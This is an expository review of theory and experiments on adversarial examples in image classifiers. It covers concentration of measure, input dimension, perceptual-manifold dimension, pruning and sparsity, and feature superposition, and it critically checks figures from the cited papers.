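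A simpler network shows how a classifier can be wrong in many directions yet almost never misclassify a random input. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned number α, and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which fits between the two spheres only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 values of α lay outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimate an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or lower. On a typical input, the effects of the values that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the input toward a direction where α is outside the range.

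With unlimited training data, the same network put every α in the right range and had no adversarial examples, so the errors were avoidable even here. The theorem is a real advance for this dataset because it replaces the question of why errors are close with the question of why there are any.

On real images, the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error much less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that holds 1% of MNIST digits but lies, on average, 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified only 0.7% of the digits, yet its errors were 1.3 away on average, so its test error did not force them to be that close. Digits vary a great deal along a few directions, and a region at the far end of one of these can hold 1% of them and still be far from the rest. When the team instead placed a flat boundary across a direction in which digits hardly vary, only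 0.01% of digits were on the wrong side, but the average distance was 0.084. This is Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, and it shows that the boundary's position relative to the data can affect the distance to errors far more than the error rate does.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compares where test errors and adversarial errors occur, using a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Test errors tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, on images that also looked harder to a person, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When the attack was restricted to the data manifold, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled test errors. The on-manifold errors in this task may therefore be just test errors that a search found, but that explanation doesn't seem to cover most adversarial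 examples.

### Classifiers that never err

As *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out, the test-error results need a classifier that makes some errors on clean inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop this requirement. They consider images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, and let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, where 1 is the density of a class spread evenly over the whole cube. Then at least a share

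1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

of the class's images are either misclassified already or within an l2 distance ε of a different label. The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but the lemma behind it gives π, which is also the version that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) use in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%. Two random points in a unit cube of CIFAR-10's dimension are typically 22.6 apart, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison. The theorem does not involve training, architecture or test error.

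However, the guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose that the images of one class use only half of each pixel's range and fill this smaller cube evenly. Each pixel then doubles the density, so with 3,072 pixels U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε passes 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube. Real classes occupy far less of the cube. The guarantee for the l-infinity norm has the same form, and at a typical attack size of 8/255 it guarantees nothing even when U = 1.

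Shafahi and colleagues also name the data distribution, rather than the dimension, as the main cause of vulnerability. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, which makes U very large. They compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

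The word "concentrated" can be confusing here because it describes two different properties. In a space with strong concentration of measure, nearly all points are close to any large set, which makes adversarial examples hard to avoid. A class concentrated in a small region has a large U, which can make adversarial examples easier to avoid. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the second property localisation.

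They build on a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, which shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its images fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The half-range class above qualifies, since its volume is 2⁻ᵈ. Localisation alone is not enough, because two small regions can lie side by side. Pal, Sulam and Vidal also show that a robust classifier does exist if the regions are small and far enough apart.

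### Adding pixels

Raising an image's resolution increases d without changing what the image shows, so it is a natural test of the effect of dimension. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier loses no robustness relative to the l2 length of the images. A classifier for the enlarged digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the original digits. Averaging reduces any adversarial change to at most 1/b of its l2 length, so an attacker needs a change at least b times as long to fool the new classifier. The enlarged images are also b times as long as the originals.

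Ordinary training didn't produce this classifier, and networks trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those trained on the originals. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the networks doubled each time the digits doubled in width, which the theorem shows is possible. The ordinarily trained networks therefore became easier to fool because of how they learned, not because the extra dimensions made the task harder.

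*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to networks' initial weights. As with a linear classifier, an l-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the l1 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The initial weights of a neuron with d inputs are usually random, with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps its output at the same scale whatever the value of d. A typical weight is then around 1/√d, so the sum of the absolute values of d such weights grows as √d. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, √d rises from 55 to 388, so the same change per pixel has about seven times the effect.

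Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, before training, the adversarial vulnerability of fully connected and convolutional networks of rectified linear units grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, almost regardless of architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not allow for the weights becoming smaller as d increases. The gradient's l2 norm does not grow with d, so vulnerability grows only if the change per pixel stays fixed, which makes the l2 length of the whole change increase with √d.

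To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size, but the l1 norm of the gradient still grew with √d, and so did vulnerability. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The networks could reach about the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every size.

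At 256 pixels, each original pixel has 64 copies, and the differences between copies are always zero in the data. These differences make up 63 of every 64 input directions, so the experiment increases the codimension along with the dimension. The growth may therefore come from the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grew with √d, as if, away from the training data, the networks returned to their behaviour at initialization.

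Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that real high-resolution photographs should help classifiers because they contain detail that copied pixels do not. They tested this on 12 groups of ImageNet classes with about 80,000 images. Adversarial training on the 256-pixel originals gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness than training the same way on shrunken copies.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes. As the resolution rose, the classes became more localised, which moved them further from the conditions of the inevitability theorems. But attacks became easier, both on ordinary networks and on those designed for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and this gap narrowed at higher resolutions.

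Their result is strong evidence against concentration of measure as the explanation for images, because the theorems' conditions fit images less well where attacks work better. Gradient growth fits the result better, since it doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. It leaves some disagreement about the robust networks. Their vulnerability still increased with resolution in this study, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong enough adversarial training removed the increase. The strength of the training may explain the difference. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture causes the increase.

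Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that robustness was generally lower in higher dimensions. However, most of the papers studied one property at a time, and it is hard to change a dataset's dimension alone. For example, reducing it can also bring the classes closer together.

Human vision gives another reason to doubt that high dimension alone explains adversarial examples. People look at the same images as a network and don't change their answers when the network does. If the geometry of photographs made nearby errors inevitable for every classifier, people would have them too. They may in fact have them. An attacker can follow a network's gradient but not a person's, so changes designed for a network are a weak test of human vision. Guo and colleagues ran a fairer test by designing changes for macaque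 visual cortex, but they measured neural responses rather than the animals' answers.

### How much of image space a network gives to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, accept that people and networks share the same input dimension, and compare how much of the input space each assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs, natural or not, that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9.

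To sample from this set, they started with an image of noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They moved the image along the gradient of the class's log-probability to raise it, clipped any pixel value that left the range, and repeated until the class's probability passed 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

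The participation ratio starts from the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, the two distances are almost equal. For points spread evenly over a k-dimensional set, the chance that the second distance is more than m times the first is m⁻ᵏ, so fitting this formula to the samples gives an estimate of k. The number of samples needed for an accurate fit grows exponentially with k, so the estimates for networks are lower bounds.

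The researchers compared these figures with the same estimates for photographs of each class. The first network in this table was trained in the ordinary way and has an accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero.

| Network and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: photographs | Nearest-neighbour: network | Nearest-neighbour: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
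| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not estimated | not estimated |

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the manifold for a text description contains every image whose similarity to that description is at least 0.6. Photographs that match a description usually score only about 0.3. Even with this strict threshold, the samples looked like noise, and the manifold for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

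Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap an exponential misalignment between networks and people. They propose that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it. If they are right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie farther from a random point.

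Both trends appeared across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of at least roughly 150. The squared distance the search travelled from noise rose from almost zero to about 600. When searches began at photographs of other classes, they travelled slightly less far, but the networks ranked in much the same order. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

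Samples from a few low-dimensional manifolds resembled their class. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, manifolds with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140 produced a recognisable deer, dog and horse. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like noise. But in all the networks, the directions in which the samples varied most were hardly closer than random directions to those in which photographs vary most.

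### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the manifold with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions, in an input space of D dimensions. They place its centre at random in the cube and ask how far it is from a second random point. Each coordinate of the difference between the two points has a variance of 1/6. The D − d directions outside the ellipsoid's own subspace therefore add (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within that subspace the second point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of the way. Treating the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R gives

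squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, the paper reports a squared distance that falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

With these radii, R is 19.3, and the formula gives 11 at full dimension, while the reported figure is 50. They differ because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A long, narrow ellipsoid leaves more of the space uncovered than a sphere with the same R, and solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52. The reported figure is therefore right for the model, and the printed formula is a poor approximation to it.

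A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, compared with 22.6 between two random points. But an l-infinity attack of size 8/255, the standard on CIFAR-10, can move an image by at most 1.74 in the l2 norm, and the unrestricted attack in the dimpled manifold experiments needed only 0.3. The model thus explains why a class might be nearer than a random point, but the distance it predicts is still larger than those at which ordinary networks fail.

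In this model, high dimension alone reduces the distance only slightly. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions but every radius is 1, the squared distance is 468, compared with 512 for a single point. Most of the reported fall to 50 comes from large radii.

### What the two measures describe

A network's class probability is a continuous function of its input, so if it exceeds 0.9 at some input inside the cube, it also exceeds 0.9 throughout a small ball around that input. The ball has as many dimensions as the input space. Every nonempty perceptual manifold of this kind therefore has topological dimension 3,072 on CIFAR-10, whether the network is robust or fragile. The figures of 3,060 and 250 instead describe how the samples spread out.

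The participation ratio also ignores scale, so it doesn't show how large a set is. Points spread evenly through a ball of radius 0.001 around one cat photograph would have a ratio near 3,072, though the ball fills almost none of the cube. The ratio can also fall when samples spread out. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in each direction, and adding a variance of 25 in just ten directions lowers the ratio to about 41. In the robust networks, some directions also narrowed, so widening in other directions doesn't fully explain their lower ratios.

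The participation ratio depends heavily on where the search starts. A million samples of uniform noise, with no network involved, would have a ratio of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. The variances of that network's samples cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise. When a network is easy to push into a class, the search stops almost at once and returns its starting point nearly unchanged. If the search started from photographs of dogs, the same network and the same "cat" set would yield images that still look like dogs, with a participation ratio presumably close to the 10 or so of ordinary photographs.

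The human side of the comparison has the opposite bias, because it relies on photographs, and people also recognise cats in many images that no camera would produce. People still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise added to every pixel, so the set of images they call cats also extends in all directions. A fair comparison would either search from noise for images that people confidently call cats or sample both sets from photographs.

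These biases make the correlation with robust accuracy harder to interpret. In a robust network, the search has to go further, and the patterns the network responds to replace more of the starting noise. The dimension and the distance then both depend on how hard it is to make the network predict a given class, which is close to what robust accuracy measures.

The threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to the test images they classify correctly, so many photographs of cats fall outside a robust network's "cat" manifold. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 would greatly increase its confidence and enlarge the manifold without changing any label or the true robust accuracy. The manifold's dimension can therefore change while the decision boundaries stay fixed, so it cannot by itself determine how close those boundaries are.

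The experiments show that an ordinary network will confidently assign almost any class to an image of noise after a very small change. This happens far from the training data, so curvature around individual photographs doesn't explain it. Adversarial training makes it much less common. Salvatore and colleagues also argue that robustness requires lower-dimensional manifolds, but none of their 18 networks had lower dimension as a training objective. Training a network directly to lower the dimension, with its confidence held fixed, would show whether robust accuracy improves as a result.

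## The weight view: sparsity and features that share directions

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues traced part of a network's fragility to its initial weights, because many small weights on many inputs can add up to a large effect. An obvious remedy is to use fewer weights. Engineers already prune networks to save memory, deleting the weights that seem to matter least and retraining the rest. Pruning can often remove more than 90% of a trained network's connections without loss of accuracy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that pruning also makes a network harder to fool, up to a point. More recent work on how networks store features suggests a different problem, that their layers have too few dimensions.

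### Sparse weights in a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 features. In one class, the first feature averages 0.5 and each of the other 99 averages 0.1. In the other class, the averages have the opposite sign. For an input at its class average, dividing F by the l1 or l2 norm of the weights gives these l-infinity and l2 distances, respectively.

| Weights | F | l-infinity distance | l2 distance |
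|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 features | 10.4 | 0.104 | 1.04 |
| Proportional to the averages | 1.24 | 0.119 | 1.11 |
| On the first feature only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An l-infinity attacker can move every feature by the full amount at once, so each weak feature adds more vulnerability than evidence, and dropping the weak features makes the classifier nearly five times as robust. An l2 attacker has to divide a fixed length among the features. The weak features help against this attacker, and dropping them halves the distance to the decision boundary.

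Sparsity also lowers accuracy here. If every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the classifier with equal weights misclassifies about 0.03% of inputs, and the one that uses only the first feature misclassifies 4.8%. Training for accuracy therefore favours dense weights in this example.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for two balanced classes. Let t be the classifier's accuracy, which they assume is the same for both classes, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the correctly classified inputs in each class. The average l2 distance, counting misclassified inputs as zero, is exactly

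(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

and the accuracy under an l-infinity attack of size ε is at most

(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

The second expression is largest when a few strong features have all the weight, but it is only an upper limit on accuracy. In the example, with ε = 0.2 and t close to 1, the limit is 52% for the classifier with equal weights and 250% for the sparse classifier. The 250% limit is uninformative because accuracy can't exceed 100% anyway. The theorem can therefore show that a dense classifier is fragile, but not that a sparse one is robust. A second theorem gives similar upper limits for more than two classes, using the difference between each class's weights and the average over all classes.

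The researchers tested this on MNIST with linear classifiers, some trained to tell 1s from 7s and others to classify all ten digits. They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained, until the 1-versus-7 classifiers had about two of their 784 weights left. Accuracy under l-infinity attack rose with sparsity until the classifiers began to lose ordinary accuracy. The average l2 distance stayed level or fell slightly. For the 1s and 7s, the first round of pruning lowered it from 2.010 to 2.001. Both results agree with the theorem.

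### A bound on the slope of a deep network

In a deep network, the slope of F varies with the input. Within distance R of an input x, the Lipschitz constant L of F bounds how fast F can change. A change to x must be at least as long as the smaller of R and F(x)/L to bring F to zero, so a small L guarantees a large distance to the boundary, up to R. With several rival classes, the bound uses the smallest of these ratios.

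For networks of rectified linear units, Guo, Zhang and colleagues bound L by multiplying the layers together:

L ≤ ‖w_c − w_k‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_h‖

Here w_c and w_k are the last-layer weights for the correct class and its rival, and ‖W_j‖ is the most that hidden layer j can stretch a vector. If there are two hidden layers that stretch by at most 3, and ‖w_c − w_k‖ is 2, then L is at most 18. An input with F = 9 is then at least 0.5 from the boundary, provided R is no smaller than that. (In the paper, each term also has a factor for the layer's active neurons, which is 1 if any neuron is active and 0 otherwise.)

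Their main theorem, Theorem 3.3, concerns random pruning. If each weight in layer j has an independent probability α_j of deletion, the expected value of L is at most

c · (1 − η)

where c depends on the weights before pruning and η increases with every α_j. They infer that sparser networks should tend to have smaller Lipschitz constants and therefore be more robust.

The theorem supports this only very weakly. According to the proof sketch, η comes from the chance that pruning switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer, which makes the output constant and L zero. That chance is negligible in any usable network. LeNet-300-100, one of the tested networks, has 100 neurons in its last hidden layer, each with 300 inputs. If half of those inputs are already zero for some image, the probability that all 100 neurons lose every active input is about 10⁻⁶⁵, even when pruning randomly deletes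 99% of the weights. The guaranteed reduction in the bound is just as small.

A simpler reason to expect random pruning to lower the bound is that deleting 75% of a layer's weights at random roughly halves its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The theorem uses this norm for l2 changes. But it gives only a loose upper bound on L. For a 300 × 100 matrix of random weights, the Frobenius norm is about six times the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Showing that the unpruned network was any steeper would require a lower bound on L.

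A more serious problem is that pruning also reduces F. The guaranteed distance is F(x)/L, and in a network without biases, halving all the weights in a layer halves both F and L, so the boundary doesn't move. Random pruning can even bring the boundary closer. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 1 on each of 100 features that each average 0.1, and pruning deletes 75 of the weights. L, which here is the l2 norm of the weights, falls from 10 to 5, but F falls from 10 to 2.5, so the l2 distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5.

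Engineers also prune the smallest weights rather than random ones. If the weights follow a normal distribution, deleting a random third of them reduces the Frobenius norm by about 18%, whereas deleting the smallest third reduces it by only 1%. Retraining can then make the remaining weights larger. The theory doesn't settle whether ordinary pruning improves robustness, so the case for it depends on experiments.

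### What pruning did to small and medium-sized networks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four networks without adversarial training. On MNIST they used LeNet-300-100, which has two fully connected hidden layers, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they used a VGG-like network and a ResNet-32. They pruned the networks in the same gradual way as the linear classifiers. For all four, accuracy under l-infinity attack and the average l2 distance increased with sparsity, up to some threshold. The l2 result is more interesting because it differs from the linear case.

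Sparse activations had a similar effect. When the researchers penalised the outputs of the hidden neurons on MNIST, the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer of LeNet-300-100 rose from 45% to 76%. Accuracy under attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, and the average l2 distance rose from 1.32 to 1.59. A stronger penalty left 95% of the neurons inactive and reduced these figures to 21.0% and 1.14, below their starting values. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.3%.

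Very heavy pruning was also harmful. The researchers tested two published networks that others had compressed as far as possible, along with their dense originals.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under l-infinity attack | Average l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | none | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | none | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

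The sparse LeNet-300-100 became more robust to l-infinity changes and less robust to l2 changes, as a linear classifier can when it drops weak features. LeNet-5 became less robust to both. Robustness, especially to l2 changes, can fall sharply before ordinary accuracy does, so engineers who monitor only accuracy during pruning would miss the drop.

The l-infinity results come from the fast gradient sign method and a randomised variant, both weak one-step attacks. The l2 evidence is better because it includes DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a short adversarial change by repeated optimisation and was among the strongest attacks at the time. Even so, these experiments can't rule out that pruning partly made short adversarial changes harder to find. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also note that two pruning studies from the same period had reached opposite conclusions about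 its effect on robustness.

### Pruned networks under stronger attacks

Later studies mostly combined pruning with adversarial training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, argued that robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. They found that a small network trained from scratch reached neither good accuracy nor good robustness, even when it started from the large network's initial weights. They recommended pruning a large network during adversarial training instead.

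Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*. They use the same product of layer norms and argue that weights close to zero are a form of sparsity, as are weights that are exactly zero. The objection about F applies too, since shrinking the weights shrinks the score. They also interpret the bound with p = 0 as a count of nonzero weights, but their theorem covers only the l2 and l-infinity norms.

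Their experiments are more useful than the theorem. They trained networks adversarially, pruned them in one step, trained them adversarially again and tested them with 100 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks had higher accuracy under attack than their unpruned originals, and the largest gain was about half a percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, 14 of 19 improved, by up to 2.8 percentage points. Some of these gains may come from the second round of adversarial training.

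Wang, Liao and colleagues also disputed Ye and colleagues' claim about small networks. They adversarially trained a VGG-16 network with 10% of its weights, starting from the full network's initial values. It reached 45.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.7% for the full network. They think Ye's group failed to find such networks because it pruned every layer by the same share, which can leave small layers with too few connections.

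Their best VGG-16 result came from a dense network. They copied a pruned network's weights back into the full-sized network, reset the missing weights to their initial values, and trained all the weights together. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.6%. Adding a penalty that pushed a large network toward sparsity failed. The benefit seems to have come from using the pruned network as a starting point for training rather than from sparsity itself.

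*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for producing pruned, robust networks under the same conditions. The team identified 26 such methods, ran the 11 with usable code, and tested the resulting 168 networks with AutoAttack, again with shifts of up to 8/255. The results below show robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 for the five methods that start from a trained, robust network and delete individual weights.

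| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |

Every pruned network in the table is less robust than the unpruned one. With VGG-16 on the same images, pruning also reduced robustness in 14 of 15 comparisons. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, 6 of 23 pruned networks were more robust than their originals. However, Piras and colleagues had trouble training several methods on that dataset and based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

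The benchmark also shows how much a weaker attack can overstate the robustness of these methods. Where the original papers had reported only PGD results on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than those measured with AutoAttack. Differences this large could easily make a small loss from pruning look like a gain.

HARP lost about four points when it removed 90% of the weights, and almost nothing more between 90% and 99%. HARP and FlyingBird, two of the most robust methods, choose how much to prune from each layer separately. Piras and colleagues suspect that this explains the two methods' advantage. The total share of zero weights is a poor guide to robustness, since networks with the same sparsity ranged from 29% to 45% in the last column of the table.

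None of this directly contradicts Guo, Zhang and colleagues, because they studied networks without adversarial training. The latest result for such networks supports them. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) use images in several styles, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They keep the weights of a trained ResNet-50 fixed and learn which ones to delete, preferring to delete weights that different styles pull in opposite directions during training.

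On one collection of such images, deleting 80% of the weights left ordinary accuracy at 96% and raised accuracy under PGD from 35.5% to 69.3%, for shifts of up to 2/255. On another, accuracy under the same attack rose from 19.1% to 34.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell by almost four points. When the attack allowed shifts of up to 8/255, both sparse networks had accuracy below 13%.

These are large gains, but Sazdar and colleagues used no more than ten PGD steps and did not use AutoAttack. The comparison also doesn't isolate sparsity, because learning which weights to delete took 100,000 training steps with random noise in the choice of weights, and the dense network had no such training. Their explanation, that weights sensitive to style are also sensitive to small changes, is a hypothesis. Giving a dense network the same amount of noisy training, then attacking both networks with AutoAttack,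 would be a better test.

### How many weights a smooth fit needs

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gives a reason to expect pruning to hurt eventually. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some noise that the network also fits. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

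√(nd/p)

A network can memorise n labels with around n parameters, but memorising them smoothly takes around nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Deleting 90% of them raises the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Choosing which weights to keep adds some flexibility, but this changes only the logarithmic factors in the limit.

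The proof uses concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so any one smooth function is extremely unlikely to match the noise in many labels. Fitting the noise requires either a steep function or a very large set of functions to choose from, and a set that large requires many parameters.

This is compatible with Guo, Zhang and colleagues' upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Pruning a network that is far steeper than it needs to be could make it smoother, until it has too few weights to fit the data smoothly. That would produce the rise and fall in their experiments, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

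The theorem is also less directly about adversarial examples than its name suggests. It requires data spread out enough for concentration of measure to apply, and photographs may behave as if d were much smaller than their number of pixels, which would reduce the number of parameters needed. A large Lipschitz constant shows only that F is steep somewhere. If the steep places are far from the boundary, or F is large wherever it is steep, boundary distances can still be large. The limit also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise in its labels.

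### Features that share directions

A network can be short of dimensions as well as parameters. A layer with m neurons has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but it may have to represent many more than m features. Nelson Elhage and co-workers showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks solve this problem by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works well if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, because most of the overlapping features are then zero.

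Suppose that feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ. The layer's state is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The second term is interference. On ordinary inputs it's small, but an attacker can choose a combination of features that makes it large.

A layer with two dimensions can store the evidence for four classes by pointing the features north, east, south and west. If xᵢ is the evidence for class i, the layer's reading for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and its reading for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. The true class is the one with the most evidence, so the input (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) belongs to class 1. The network classifies it correctly, since the readings for classes 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 0.3.

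Making class 2 the true class means closing the gap of 0.5 between x₁ and x₂, which takes a change of length 0.35. Fooling the network takes a change of only 0.25. Lowering x₁ and x₄ by 0.125 and raising x₂ and x₃ by 0.125 gives (0.875, 0.625, 0.325, 0.075), where both readings are 0.55. Class 1 still has 0.25 more evidence than class 2, but any further change in the same direction makes the network choose class 2. Half of the squared length of this change comes from x₃ and x₄, which don't affect which of classes 1 and 2 is the true class.

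### A classifier with too few dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied a larger version of this problem. Each input consists of k groups of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the true class is the group with the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, where m is less than k, and then computes a score for each class. The networks were more than 95% accurate. Because the true class follows from a formula, the researchers could check whether an attack had changed it.

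If W is the matrix that compresses the input, the l2 change that most increases the score of class b relative to class a points along

Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where w_a and w_b are the two classes' weights in the last layer. This is the gradient of the score difference, as for any linear classifier. When the directions overlap, it has components in the groups for other classes too. PGD found changes close to this direction, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. That agreement is reassuring but weak evidence for the theory, because PGD follows the gradient of a linear network whether or not features overlap.

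A better test is to remove the overlap by setting m = k. The networks then learned perpendicular directions for the classes, and none of the 1,000 attacks attempted at each size produced an adversarial example, because every change that altered the network's prediction also altered the true class. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

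The result for m = k is expected, because a network with enough dimensions can compute the true rule exactly, leaving no errors for an attack to find. The experiment therefore shows that a shortage of dimensions can be enough to cause adversarial examples, but it can't show how much of image networks' fragility comes from such a shortage.

The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together changes none of the overlaps between them, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same weak directions in the input. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and varied how the inputs for different classes occurred together. When classes occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred together in pairs, 33%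 transferred. When the classes followed a circular order, with neighbours often present together, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% transferred. This answers the objection that leftover random weights can't explain transfer, because the data determine which directions overlap in these networks.

### Evidence from image networks

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and gave them a narrow layer of m dimensions before the final scores. They asked whether overlaps in the last layer predict how an attack affects classes other than its source and target. For an attack from class a to class b, the predicted effect on class c is w_c·(w_b − w_a). The measured effect is how much the attack raises the score of class c, estimated from the gradient of that score.

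On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 for m = 2 and 0.16 for m = 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 for m = 20 and 0.34 for m = 100. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

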